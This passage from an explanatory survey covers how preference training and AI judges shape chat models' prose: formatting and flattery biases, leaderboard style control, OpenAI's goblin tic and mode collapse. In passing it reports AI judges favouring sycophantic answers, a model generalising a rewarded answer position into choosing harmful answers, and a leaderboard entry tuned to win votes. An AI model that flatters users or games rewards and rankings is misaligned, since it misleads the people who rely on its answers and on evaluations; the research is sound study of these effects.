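Two human annotators chose Markdown in 57% of a sample of 30 pairs. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other judges chose it 73–97% of the time. Soumik takes this as evidence that the judges are biased rather than responding to a real gain in readability. That may be right, but two annotators and 30 pairs are a small sample, and the participants in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study liked structured answers nearly 90% of the time. Whether a judge overrates formatting seems to depend on the questions, the kind of formatting and which people it is compared with.

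Bharadwaj and colleagues found clearer evidence on flattery when they tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The AI judges preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models in the same study did not prefer it more often than people did, so a developer who switched from a reward model to an AI judge could unintentionally make a chat model more flattering.

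Developers can give an AI judge detailed criteria and expect it to apply them to every pair. In the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 gave each answer separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well it followed instructions. The preferred answers were only 13% longer than the rejected ones, and Zhang and colleagues found weaker formatting preferences there than in the datasets that asked for a single overall choice.

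Training on AI-written data may also make reward models favour particular models' prose. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers by a range of chat models and measured how likely each of ten language models was to have written each answer, relative to the other nine. If a reward model didn't favour any one model's style, its scores should be unrelated to this relative likelihood. The average correlations were weak, at about 0.1 in either direction, but for some individual models they reached 0.2 to 0.4. The method can't fully separate a model's style from its content, so part of the effect may reflect real differences in the quality of the content.

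### Separating style from content on leaderboards

The same problem affects public rankings of chat models. On Chatbot Arena, a user sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The operators turn the votes into a score for each model with the Bradley-Terry formula, so a model can climb by writing answers that look better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control, which adds the differences in style to the formula:

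P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, z is a list of the style differences between their answers, and γ holds a weight for each difference. The length difference is (length_A − length_B) ÷ (length_A + length_B). LMSYS then puts it on a common scale with the other features. Dividing by the total length makes 20 extra tokens count for a lot when the other answer has 20 tokens and very little when it has 500.

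Fitting the formula to the votes estimates the models' strengths and the style weights together. Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, followed by lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold type (0.019). If two models are equally strong and one answer is one unit longer on the common scale, the longer answer should win σ(0.249), or about 56%, of the votes. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, apparently because answers with lists also tended to be longer.

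A 56% chance of winning is a small advantage in any one vote, but the leading models were close enough for it to change their order. When the rankings were adjusted for style, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

Style control can remove credit that an answer deserves. A longer answer to a mathematics problem may win because it shows the working, but the formula would attribute part of that win to style. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and proposes randomised trials, which could vary an answer's length or formatting while keeping its content fixed, much as the counterfactual pairs do.

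It can also remove too little, because it only corrects for features that someone has thought to measure. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to the correction, after the operators noticed that newer models wrote more emotionally. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The number of emojis had almost no effect, which fits the finding that people don't share GPT-4's preference for them. With the extra features, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

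The Llama 4 entry shows that leaderboards can influence style as well as measure it. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They added the public version separately and changed their rules. Other leaderboards have also adopted the correction, including the one described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

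Tone is harder to separate from content than length is. In LMArena's data, very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, which makes little sense as a preference about tone. In LMArena's example of a very negative answer, a user asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the model correctly replied that the question was nonsense. Voters may have preferred such answers because they were correct.

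## Two cases in which a reward changed a model's wording

To show that a reward changed a chat model's prose, researchers have to compare the scores that outputs received during training with how the model later wrote. Companies rarely publish such comparisons, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published one in 2026. OpenAI's covers a few words for mischievous creatures, and Google DeepMind's covers 101 features of grammar, vocabulary and layout.

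### OpenAI's goblins

Early in 2026, users noticed that ChatGPT had started comparing all sorts of problems to goblins. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a post on the forum Hacker News, pants2 described a chat in which ChatGPT used the word three times in four messages, once in "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced the habit to one of its training rewards.

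OpenAI had first measured the habit in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users were complaining that the model was overfamiliar, so the company was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A word can still be rare after a 175% rise, and OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed.

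GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise, and this time OpenAI looked for the cause. It found that the words were concentrated in "Nerdy", a user-selectable personality whose system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a habit learned from the internet would have been spread more evenly. The concentration doesn't show that training was responsible, though, because a prompt for playful language could increase goblin mentions by itself.

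OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to give higher scores to outputs containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets.

Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the explanation that creatures came up more often in tasks where high scores were easy to get. An audit would need at least 21 datasets to produce the figure of 76.2%, with outputs that mention creatures scoring higher in 16 of them. If the words made no difference and the datasets were independent, 16 or more out of 21 would occur about 1% of the time. But the percentage doesn't show how large the bonus was. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the word from the effect of a playful style, since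 an output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the output again would separate them, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for jargon.

### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

A third of the goblin mentions came from responses without the Nerdy personality, although OpenAI had applied the reward only to responses with it. The company therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if mentions went from 10 to 30 per 1,000 outputs with the prompt, they might have gone from 1 to 3 without it.

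*RL creates split personas*, an essay on reinforcement learning, argues that a reward in one setting can change a model's behaviour in general and can also teach it to behave differently in that setting. If Nerdy training had taught the model to mention goblins only when it saw the Nerdy prompt, the two rates would have moved apart. Since they rose roughly in proportion, much of the change seems to have been general.

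Habits other than wording can also spread to unrelated questions. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), researchers trained models on multiple-choice mathematics questions, rewarding them for choosing option A. On an unrelated question, one small model then chose a harmful answer 84% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B. The starting model and a version trained without the bias almost never chose it in either position. This result comes from a single prompt, so it shows only that such a transfer can happen.

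*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in code. Programs with several helper functions earned high rewards early in training because they worked better. By step 6 the model was writing elaborate helpers even where they broke a rule about the name of the main function. The researchers could see the problem only in a separate count of naming errors, not in the total reward.

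### How rewarded outputs become training examples

OpenAI also found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data for GPT-5.5. The company describes a feedback loop in which outputs from reinforcement learning are reused as example answers in SFT.

This loop can make a habit more common if the habit raises the score and the developer selects high-scoring outputs. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs mention goblins, but 2% of those chosen as examples do. A model that imitates those examples perfectly will mention goblins in 2% of its answers before its own reinforcement learning begins. This would happen even if the developer had already dropped the reward that started the habit.

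GPT-5.5 fits this explanation reasonably well. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. However, OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, and it is unclear from the account whether the Nerdy reward was also used in that training. The goblins found in the SFT data show how GPT-5.5 could have inherited the habit, but not how much of it came from that data.

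The search also found other creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need", so mentioning a frog in an answer about ponds is not a tic. A filter that deletes every example that mentions an animal would therefore remove some good writing.

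### The repairs and what remains unexplained

Goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, where most of them occurred, in mid-March 2026. For future models, the company removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to the model's Codex prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and banned talk of creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

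OpenAI's account doesn't report results from a model trained after the repairs, which would be the best test of its explanation. It also doesn't explain why the creatures first appeared. Reinforcement learning can only reward wording that the model already produces at least occasionally. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a run in which a word-choice habit took hold at about step 116, but the model had been using some of that vocabulary before then.

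The goblins may have had a similar start in programmers' slang. Engineers have long blamed faults on gremlins, and a commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, an outsider's investigation of the habit, quoted an old Unix manual about "a gnome deep in the system". That would explain how the model learned the metaphor, but not why the Nerdy reward scored it above other playful ones. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward came from human comparisons, an AI judge or something else. A few raters may have favored answers that mentioned goblins, or an AI judge may have treated goblins as evidence that an answer was nerdy enough. It is also unclear how much of the November rise came from this reward, since OpenAI says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

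### A model that judged its own moral arguments

In the Google DeepMind case, the model's register changed. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small chat model, Gemma 4 4B, to argue about moral dilemmas and used the model as its own judge. They hoped that learning to argue well would improve its moral judgement.

The prompts used 156 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A logic program had confirmed that in each dilemma, no action could satisfy both competing duties. Each of the 780 prompts asked the model to resolve one dilemma from one of five ethical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics.

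For each prompt the model wrote eight answers, then compared all 28 possible pairs in both orders. If reversing the order changed its choice, the pair counted as a tie. A version of the Bradley-Terry formula that allows for ties converted the 56 judgements into a strength, s, for each answer. The reward was

r = s − 0.30 × (answer's length − average length) ÷ standard deviation of the lengths

where the average and standard deviation come from the eight answers. An answer one standard deviation longer than average therefore lost 0.30. Training made an answer more likely if its reward beat the average of the other seven. These updates applied to the visible answer and not to the reasoning before it, and a KL penalty with β at 0.02 covered both.

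The model went through the prompts twice, so the researchers could compare its earlier and later answers to each one. The earlier answers tended to explore a dilemma and give reasons, while the later ones tended to announce a verdict. An early answer about executing a criminal said that a person has unconditional worth "because it is a rational agent". A later one began its resolution of the question with "we must move beyond sentimentality".

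The table gives the lowest and highest change across the five ethical viewpoints.

| Feature | Change from first to second pass |
|---|---|
| "Must", "should" | +24% to +49% |
| Time adverbials | +57% to +94% |
| "Not" | +19% to +55% |
| "Because" | −29% to −2% |
| "Though", "although" | −39% to −11% |
| Sentence length | −8% to −5% |
| Headings | −16% to −8% |
| "Can", "may", "might" | −13% to +27% |

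Much of the rise in "must" and "should" went along with longer answers. The rise was 1.01 standard deviations overall, but 0.26 after the researchers accounted for length. "Can", "may" and "might" also rose under every viewpoint except the Kantian one, so the model didn't simply replace words of possibility with words of certainty.

To see whether the reward favoured these changes, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues estimated how much an answer's advantage over the other seven rose or fell with each feature. These estimates had a correlation of 0.61 with how much the features had changed. "Must" and similar words had the largest positive link with reward. Half of the features that changed consistently had a statistically reliable link with reward, and 82% of those changed in the rewarded direction.

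With a correlation of 0.61, other influences are possible. Bullet points became more common even though the reward slightly disfavoured them. Answers also grew from 780 words to 1,078 during training, although the length penalty had cancelled the judge's preference for longer ones. The penalty compared only the eight answers to one prompt, so it couldn't stop all eight from getting longer together.

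The new register carried over to tasks outside the training set. On everyday advice questions, the share of indirect replies fell from 25.5% to 6.2%, by the models' own scoring. A larger judge model that hadn't been through this training found a fall from 11.2% to 0.6%. On difficult moral choices, the model changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases when the researchers reversed the options, down from 14.3%. The model wrote more decisively, but its judgement didn't improve. Its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted users' framing of a problem slightly more often.

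### How strong the causal evidence is

Both investigations compared outputs for the same prompt, so differences in subject matter can't explain the link between wording and reward. The DeepMind study has stronger evidence that the reward drove the change, because it covers many features, and those with a stronger link to reward generally increased more. That pattern is harder to explain by an unrelated cause than a single word becoming more common. But some features overlap, such as shorter sentences and simpler grammar, which tend to occur together, so the study has fewer separate pieces of evidence than its count of 101 features suggests.

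De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also tested whether the model had instead picked up its style from old novels, by training another copy on synthetic dilemmas. That copy reproduced 69% of the significant changes, typically at 92% of their original size, so the novels can't have been the main cause. But the team ran each version only once. They also never used a separate, fixed judge, so it is unclear whether the register depends on a model judging itself.

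Neither investigation included the most direct test, which is to remove the suspected part of the reward and train again. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how this can work, in experiments where a judge's hidden preference for one animal over another passed to a model through scores. The researchers scored every output with two judges and trained on

r = c + αs

Here c is the average of the two scores and s is half the difference between them. The reward r equals one judge's score when α is 1 and only the shared part, c, when α is 0. In two set-ups, changing α to 0 stopped the preference from transferring, although training still changed the model just as much overall. The part that carried the preference made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance. OpenAI could test its goblin explanation in a similar way, by training one copy of a model with the Nerdy reward and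 another with that reward minus its bonus for creature words.

### Why outsiders can rarely check

Outsiders can count words in a model's answers, but they usually can't see how those answers scored in training. The leaderboard company Arena had enough traffic to plot the rise of creature words across GPT models. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* relied on about an hour of prompting. GPT-5.5 didn't mention a goblin in any of ten replies to a question about fantasy and adventure, and other prompts were little better at eliciting one. The article concluded that the evidence went against RLHF as the cause, then added a link to OpenAI's account, which attributed the creature words to a reward.

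The small samples made that mistake easy. If goblins appear in 1% of replies, ten replies will contain none about 90% of the time. Even thousands of replies wouldn't have shown which reward was responsible. To identify it, OpenAI needed the training outputs, each reward's separate scores, usage figures for each personality and the SFT data.

A well-funded university could repeat the moral argumentation experiment on an open model, since each run took about a day on 32 specialised chips. However, it would learn about that model, not about the rewards used to train ChatGPT or Gemini.

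In November 2026 OpenAI began to admit some outside researchers. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside the company, with limited access, including to training. The team will look for models that try to subvert their own alignment or control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who say the programme falls far short of that.

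## Why preference training narrows the range of answers

A chat model that gets the same request several times tends to give much the same answer. In TWiT.tv's *Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic* (2026), the presenter Mikah Sargent opened five fresh chats with GPT-6 and asked each for a short text cancelling dinner with a friend. All five replies apologised and none gave a reason. Three contained the words "I need to cancel dinner tonight", and the other two were identical.

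Five replies are too few to establish a pattern, but larger studies find the same tendency. Researchers call it mode collapse, after the mode, the most common value in a set of data. Any training that makes some answers more likely must make others less likely. Preference training can shift these probabilities far out of proportion to what raters preferred because of how the RLHF objective is defined.

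### How a slight preference grows

For a single prompt with possible answers y, the objective is the average reward minus the KL penalty:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

To find the model that maximises J, take each answer's starting probability, multiply it by e^(r(y)/β), and divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) ÷ Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

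Rearranging gives r(y) = β · ln[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β · ln Z. If we substitute this into the objective, the terms containing π_ref cancel and leave

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every model. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π is π*, so π* is the optimum. DPO starts from the same objective, so it has the same optimum.

Comparing two answers, a and b, removes Z:

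π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · e^((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by an exponential of the reward gap. In Juzek and Ward's second experiment, participants chose the wordy version of an abstract 52.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.524/0.476), or 0.096. The table shows how that gap affects a model that chooses between a wordy and a plain version.

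| β | Odds of the wordy version multiplied by | Final share, starting from 50% | Final share, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.4% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 72% | 2.6% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 87% | 6.5% |
| 0.01 | About 15,000 | 99.99% | 99.3% |

At β = 1, a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer ends up giving each one as often as raters choose it. Any smaller β exaggerates the raters' preferences. If their preference for "delves" were equally slight, β would have to be about 0.015 to produce the 570-fold excess of that word in GPT-3.5's abstracts.

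The calculation assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices, that the reward model has learned the gap exactly, and that training continues until it reaches the optimum. None of these assumptions is quite true in practice. Developers usually stop training earlier, which weakens the effect, while a reward model that exaggerates the raters' preference strengthens it. Some recent pipelines also have no KL penalty, including the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 Think, as Karouzos and colleagues note. With β at zero, the optimum is to write only the highest-scoring answers, and any variety remains only because training stops before reaching it.

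The amplification applies to measurement error too. Juzek and Ward's estimate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the true preference could plausibly be anywhere from 49.3% to 55.5%. At β = 0.1, a preference of 49.3% would make the wordy version slightly rarer, while one of 55.5% would multiply its odds by about nine. An experiment of that size is too small to show whether training would suppress a habit or make it conspicuous.

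### Why the objective itself can favour one answer

At the same optimum, every answer that the starting model could write keeps some probability, because an exponential is never zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) treats this as a guarantee against mode collapse. The guarantee is technically true but has little practical value, because an answer's probability can be so small that no user will ever see it.

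GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the optimal model often gives a narrow range of answers, even with high-quality data, unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation. If so, better optimisation would make the narrowing worse. They find that common settings prevent the optimal model from giving every high-reward answer a high probability.

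The first cause is a small β. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001, reportedly a common value, makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

The second problem arises when rewards are equal, as they often are in RLVR, where every correct answer may earn 1. The exponential is then 1, so the ratio between two correct answers' probabilities is the same at the optimum as it was at the start, whatever the value of β. If one solution started out 15 times as likely as another, it is still 15 times as likely.

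When the rewards and the starting probabilities both differ, β determines which answer ends up more likely. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a common answer has a reward of 0.75, while a better one has a reward of 1.0 but starts out about 6.7 times less likely. The two end up equally likely at β = 0.132. At β = 0.05 the better answer is about 22 times as likely as the common one, and at high values of β the common answer keeps most of its initial advantage.

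Their remedy changes the rewards of all answers that score above a chosen threshold. It takes the good answer z that the starting model found most likely, and gives every other good answer y the reward

r(z) + β · ln[π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)]

The second term is a bonus for rare answers. It exactly cancels z's initial advantage, so all the good answers are equally likely at the optimum. Answers below the threshold keep their ordinary rewards.

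In the simplest test, the team trained a small Qwen model to produce a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start. Many of the runs with the changed reward produced both numbers about equally often.

The ordinary runs collapsed more completely than the optimum would suggest, since equal rewards should have left the ratio between 1 and 2 alone. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on what happens during training. In an idealised version without a KL penalty, they show that

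rate of change of ln(p₁ / p₂) = p₁ · a₁ − p₂ · a₂

where p is an answer's current probability and a is the amount by which its reward exceeds the model's average. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another 20%, and wrong answers 40%. The average reward is 0.6, so both correct answers exceed it by 0.4. The first gets an update of 0.16 and the second 0.08, and the lead grows although the two are equally good.

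Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, which seems too strong when rewards are exactly equal. In their formula, the drift slows as the wrong answers disappear, because the average reward rises towards 1 and *a* falls towards zero. Chance probably also contributes, because a model learns only from the answers it happens to write, and an answer that drops out of those samples stops receiving reward.

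GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy had mixed results on open-ended requests. They trained another small Qwen model on real users' requests, using scores from a reward model. Models trained with two standard algorithms gave an average of 3.96 and 3.88 clearly different answers per prompt, compared with 4.01 for the starting model. Models trained with two versions of the remedy gave 4.14 and 4.62, and also scored higher on a reward model not used in training. But their answers were no more varied in meaning than those from the standard algorithms, and less varied than the starting model's.

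### Raters' taste for familiar text

So far, raters have had to prefer one particular wording to another. In a theory by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, they only need to prefer whatever sounds familiar. (This is a different team from the one that studied bold type and lists.) Psychologists have long found that people like things they have met before and tend to judge easily processed text to be more truthful. Zhang and colleagues call the equivalent tendency in raters typicality bias, and use the starting model's own probabilities as a measure of how typical an answer is:

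r(y) = r_true(y) + α · ln π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. When we put this reward into the optimum, the exponential of (α/β) · ln π_ref(y) becomes π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. Combined with the π_ref(y) already there, this gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · e^(r_true(y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Among equally good answers, the last factor is the same for all, so training simply raises each starting probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales.

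Suppose a base model has three equally good phrasings, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that α equals β, which makes the power 2. Squaring the probabilities and dividing by the sum of the squares, 0.46, gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The trained model therefore uses the third phrasing about once in 50 answers instead of once in ten. At power 4, the probabilities would be 0.94, 0.06 and 0.001.

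To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. α was 0.57 ± 0.07 when one base model measured typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 when another did, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance.

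It is less clear whether a positive α reflects a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear prose tends to be predictable. A rater who marks down a muddled answer for being unhelpful is rating properly, but would still contribute to a positive α.

Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the log-likelihood per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Their α of 0.57 therefore has to be divided by the answer's length. For a 200-token answer, with β at 0.1, this raises the power only to about 1.03. Without the division, the power would be 6.7, which would almost eliminate everything except the favourite. A power of 1.03 can still matter, because small differences accumulate over a long text. An answer whose tokens were each 10% more likely would gain about 0.05 of reward, and its odds would rise by a factor of about 1.7.

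Typicality bias explains why a model settles on the most probable of several equally good phrasings, but it can't easily explain words such as "delves" or "tapestry". These were rare in the human text that base models learn from, so a preference for typical text should have made them rarer. Something else must have raised their score, such as an association with expert writing, before the same amplification could make them common.

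### Asking for several answers at once

If post-training has concentrated the model's answers without erasing the alternatives, a different prompt might recover those alternatives. In verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks the model for several answers in one reply, each with a probability. In a stricter version, the user asks only for answers with a probability below 0.10.

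They argue that mode collapse affects each kind of request differently. The most typical reply to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is the most typical coffee joke, but a reply to a request for five jokes with their probabilities has to contain a range of jokes, and a good one should resemble the range in the model's pretraining data. A test with the names of US states supports this. When asked directly for a state, models kept naming California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for states with their probabilities, the probabilities it gave, averaged over ten attempts, were close to each state's frequency in a public pretraining dataset.

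In tests on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. Larger models gained more. Quality fell somewhat for smaller models, apparently because writing five answers at once is harder than writing one, but asking the model to think first largely prevented this.

People also noticed the difference. For each kind of text, 30 participants rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

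| | Direct request | Request for a list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list, perhaps because a model is less likely to repeat a joke it has already written in the same response. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories.

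Verbalized sampling also helped models simulate people being asked to donate to a charity. The simulated donations came closer to those of real participants, and the replies were more varied, but their language was still more complex than the participants' own. The method therefore restores variety but doesn't necessarily restore a human register.

### How researchers measure diversity

Two answers can share an idea but few words, or most of their words but not the idea, so results depend heavily on the measure. These are the main ones:

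- **Distinct word sequences.** Count the different sequences of one to five words in a set of answers, and divide by the number expected from random draws of the same size. This measures variety of wording.
- **Embedding distance.** A separate model converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when the texts are unrelated. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs.
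- **Vendi score.** This turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen completely unrelated ones score 16.
- **Contradiction.** A classifier judges whether one answer contradicts another or follows from it. This can detect opposite opinions in similar wording.
- **Collision probability.** This is the chance that two independent answers are the same, or Σ p². Its inverse is another effective number of answers.

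For the three phrasings in the earlier example, the collision probability is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.46, equivalent to about 2.2 equally common phrasings. After training with a power of 2, it rises to 0.65, equivalent to about 1.5 phrasings.

### Diversity after each stage of training

Karouzos and colleagues had 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 write 16 answers to each prompt, on 15 tasks ranging from coding to fiction. The table shows how much of the base model's embedding distance remained, on average, after each stage.

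| | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | – | – | 93% |

The last row is the average for six models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Their range of answers narrowed only a little, so optimising against a reward doesn't always narrow it much.

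Zhang and colleagues measured diversity in Tülu 3 70B on a poem continuation task. The base model scored 45.4%. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and to 10.8% after preference training with DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed near 30% after both stages, so a different prompt could still recover much of the lost variety.

Olmo 3 Think wrote stories that were more alike in meaning than the base model's, even though their wording was more varied. The embedding distance between stories was 0.20, against 0.54 for the base model, while the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A reader may therefore find two of these stories very similar even if they share few sentences. Across all tasks, the effective number of different answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

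A fall in diversity can be an improvement if it happens because the model makes fewer mistakes. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. On a benchmark of checkable instructions, 83% of the fall remained, so it was mostly real narrowing. On a set of short programming tasks, only 38% remained, so most of the lost diversity came from wrong programs.

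Turning off the Think model's written reasoning made its answers less accurate on hard tasks but, with small exceptions, no more varied. The narrowing is therefore in the trained model and doesn't come from the reasoning it writes before answering.

### Similarity within and between models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied whether different companies' models give the same answers. The researchers chose 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and collected 50 answers to each from 25 leading models. When a model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

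Some of the overlap was word for word. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models gave answers that seemed to fall into just two groups, one about a river and one about a weaver.

These similarities are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to the same request should be. The study reported a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but most of those pairs answered different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer baseline in 43 models' answers from the original study. They compared answers to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these answers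 had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

This reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs did, even with a sampling method designed to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues' baseline also comes from model-written answers, which may share a style that raises every score.

The time metaphors were more concentrated than originally described. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of the original answers, 90.2% compared it to a river and only 3.3% to weaving. In a newer set of 15 models, 80.5% of answers used a river. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

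People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a human group might also favour it. Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Comparing finished chat models also can't show that preference training made their answers similar. Shared pretraining text could contribute, and so could training on example answers generated by other companies' models.

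### When training collapses onto a single word

In extreme cases, preference training can reduce a model's writing to repetition. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained the base model Llama 2 7B to rank lists of four responses about driving. On lists it hadn't seen, it put the best response first 99.5% of the time. But when it generated text, almost every sample consisted of the fragment "textt" over and over.

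The collapse was possible because a ranking loss, like the Bradley-Terry formula, depends only on differences between scores. Li and colleagues found that training had shifted the model's internal state in the same direction at every position, for both good and bad responses. In the collapsing models they examined, this shift lowered the log-probability of both by 15 to 65 per token, but changed the gap between them by no more than 2.7. The loss therefore did little to stop the shift, which grew until it made one obscure token more likely than any sensible word.

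There is direct evidence that the shift causes the collapse. Adding it to an untouched base model produced the same collapse, while adding random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the original shift's effect from a collapsed model's output scores reduced the share of broken outputs from 100% to zero on 60 prompts.

The collapse occurred in 14 of the 17 base models tested, though most of these runs used a loss that differs from standard DPO. That loss scores a response by its average log-probability per token and, at the setting used, keeps widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses until it reaches about 42 per token. Standard DPO adds up the scores over the whole response and largely stops widening the gap at about 0.3 per token. It did not cause the collapse, even with three times as much training. SimPO, a published variant of DPO that also averages per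 token, stops at about 2.4. When the team retrained all of a base model's weights with three times the usual amount of training, SimPO broke 80% or more of the outputs.

This failure can't explain the voice of commercial chatbots, because no company would release a model that only writes "textt". But it shows that a developer can't judge how well a model writes from how well it ranks responses written by others. In 17 of the team's runs on general chat data, the models that ranked responses best tended to write the answers that independent reward models scored lowest.

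### Fine-tuning can also leave a model too diverse

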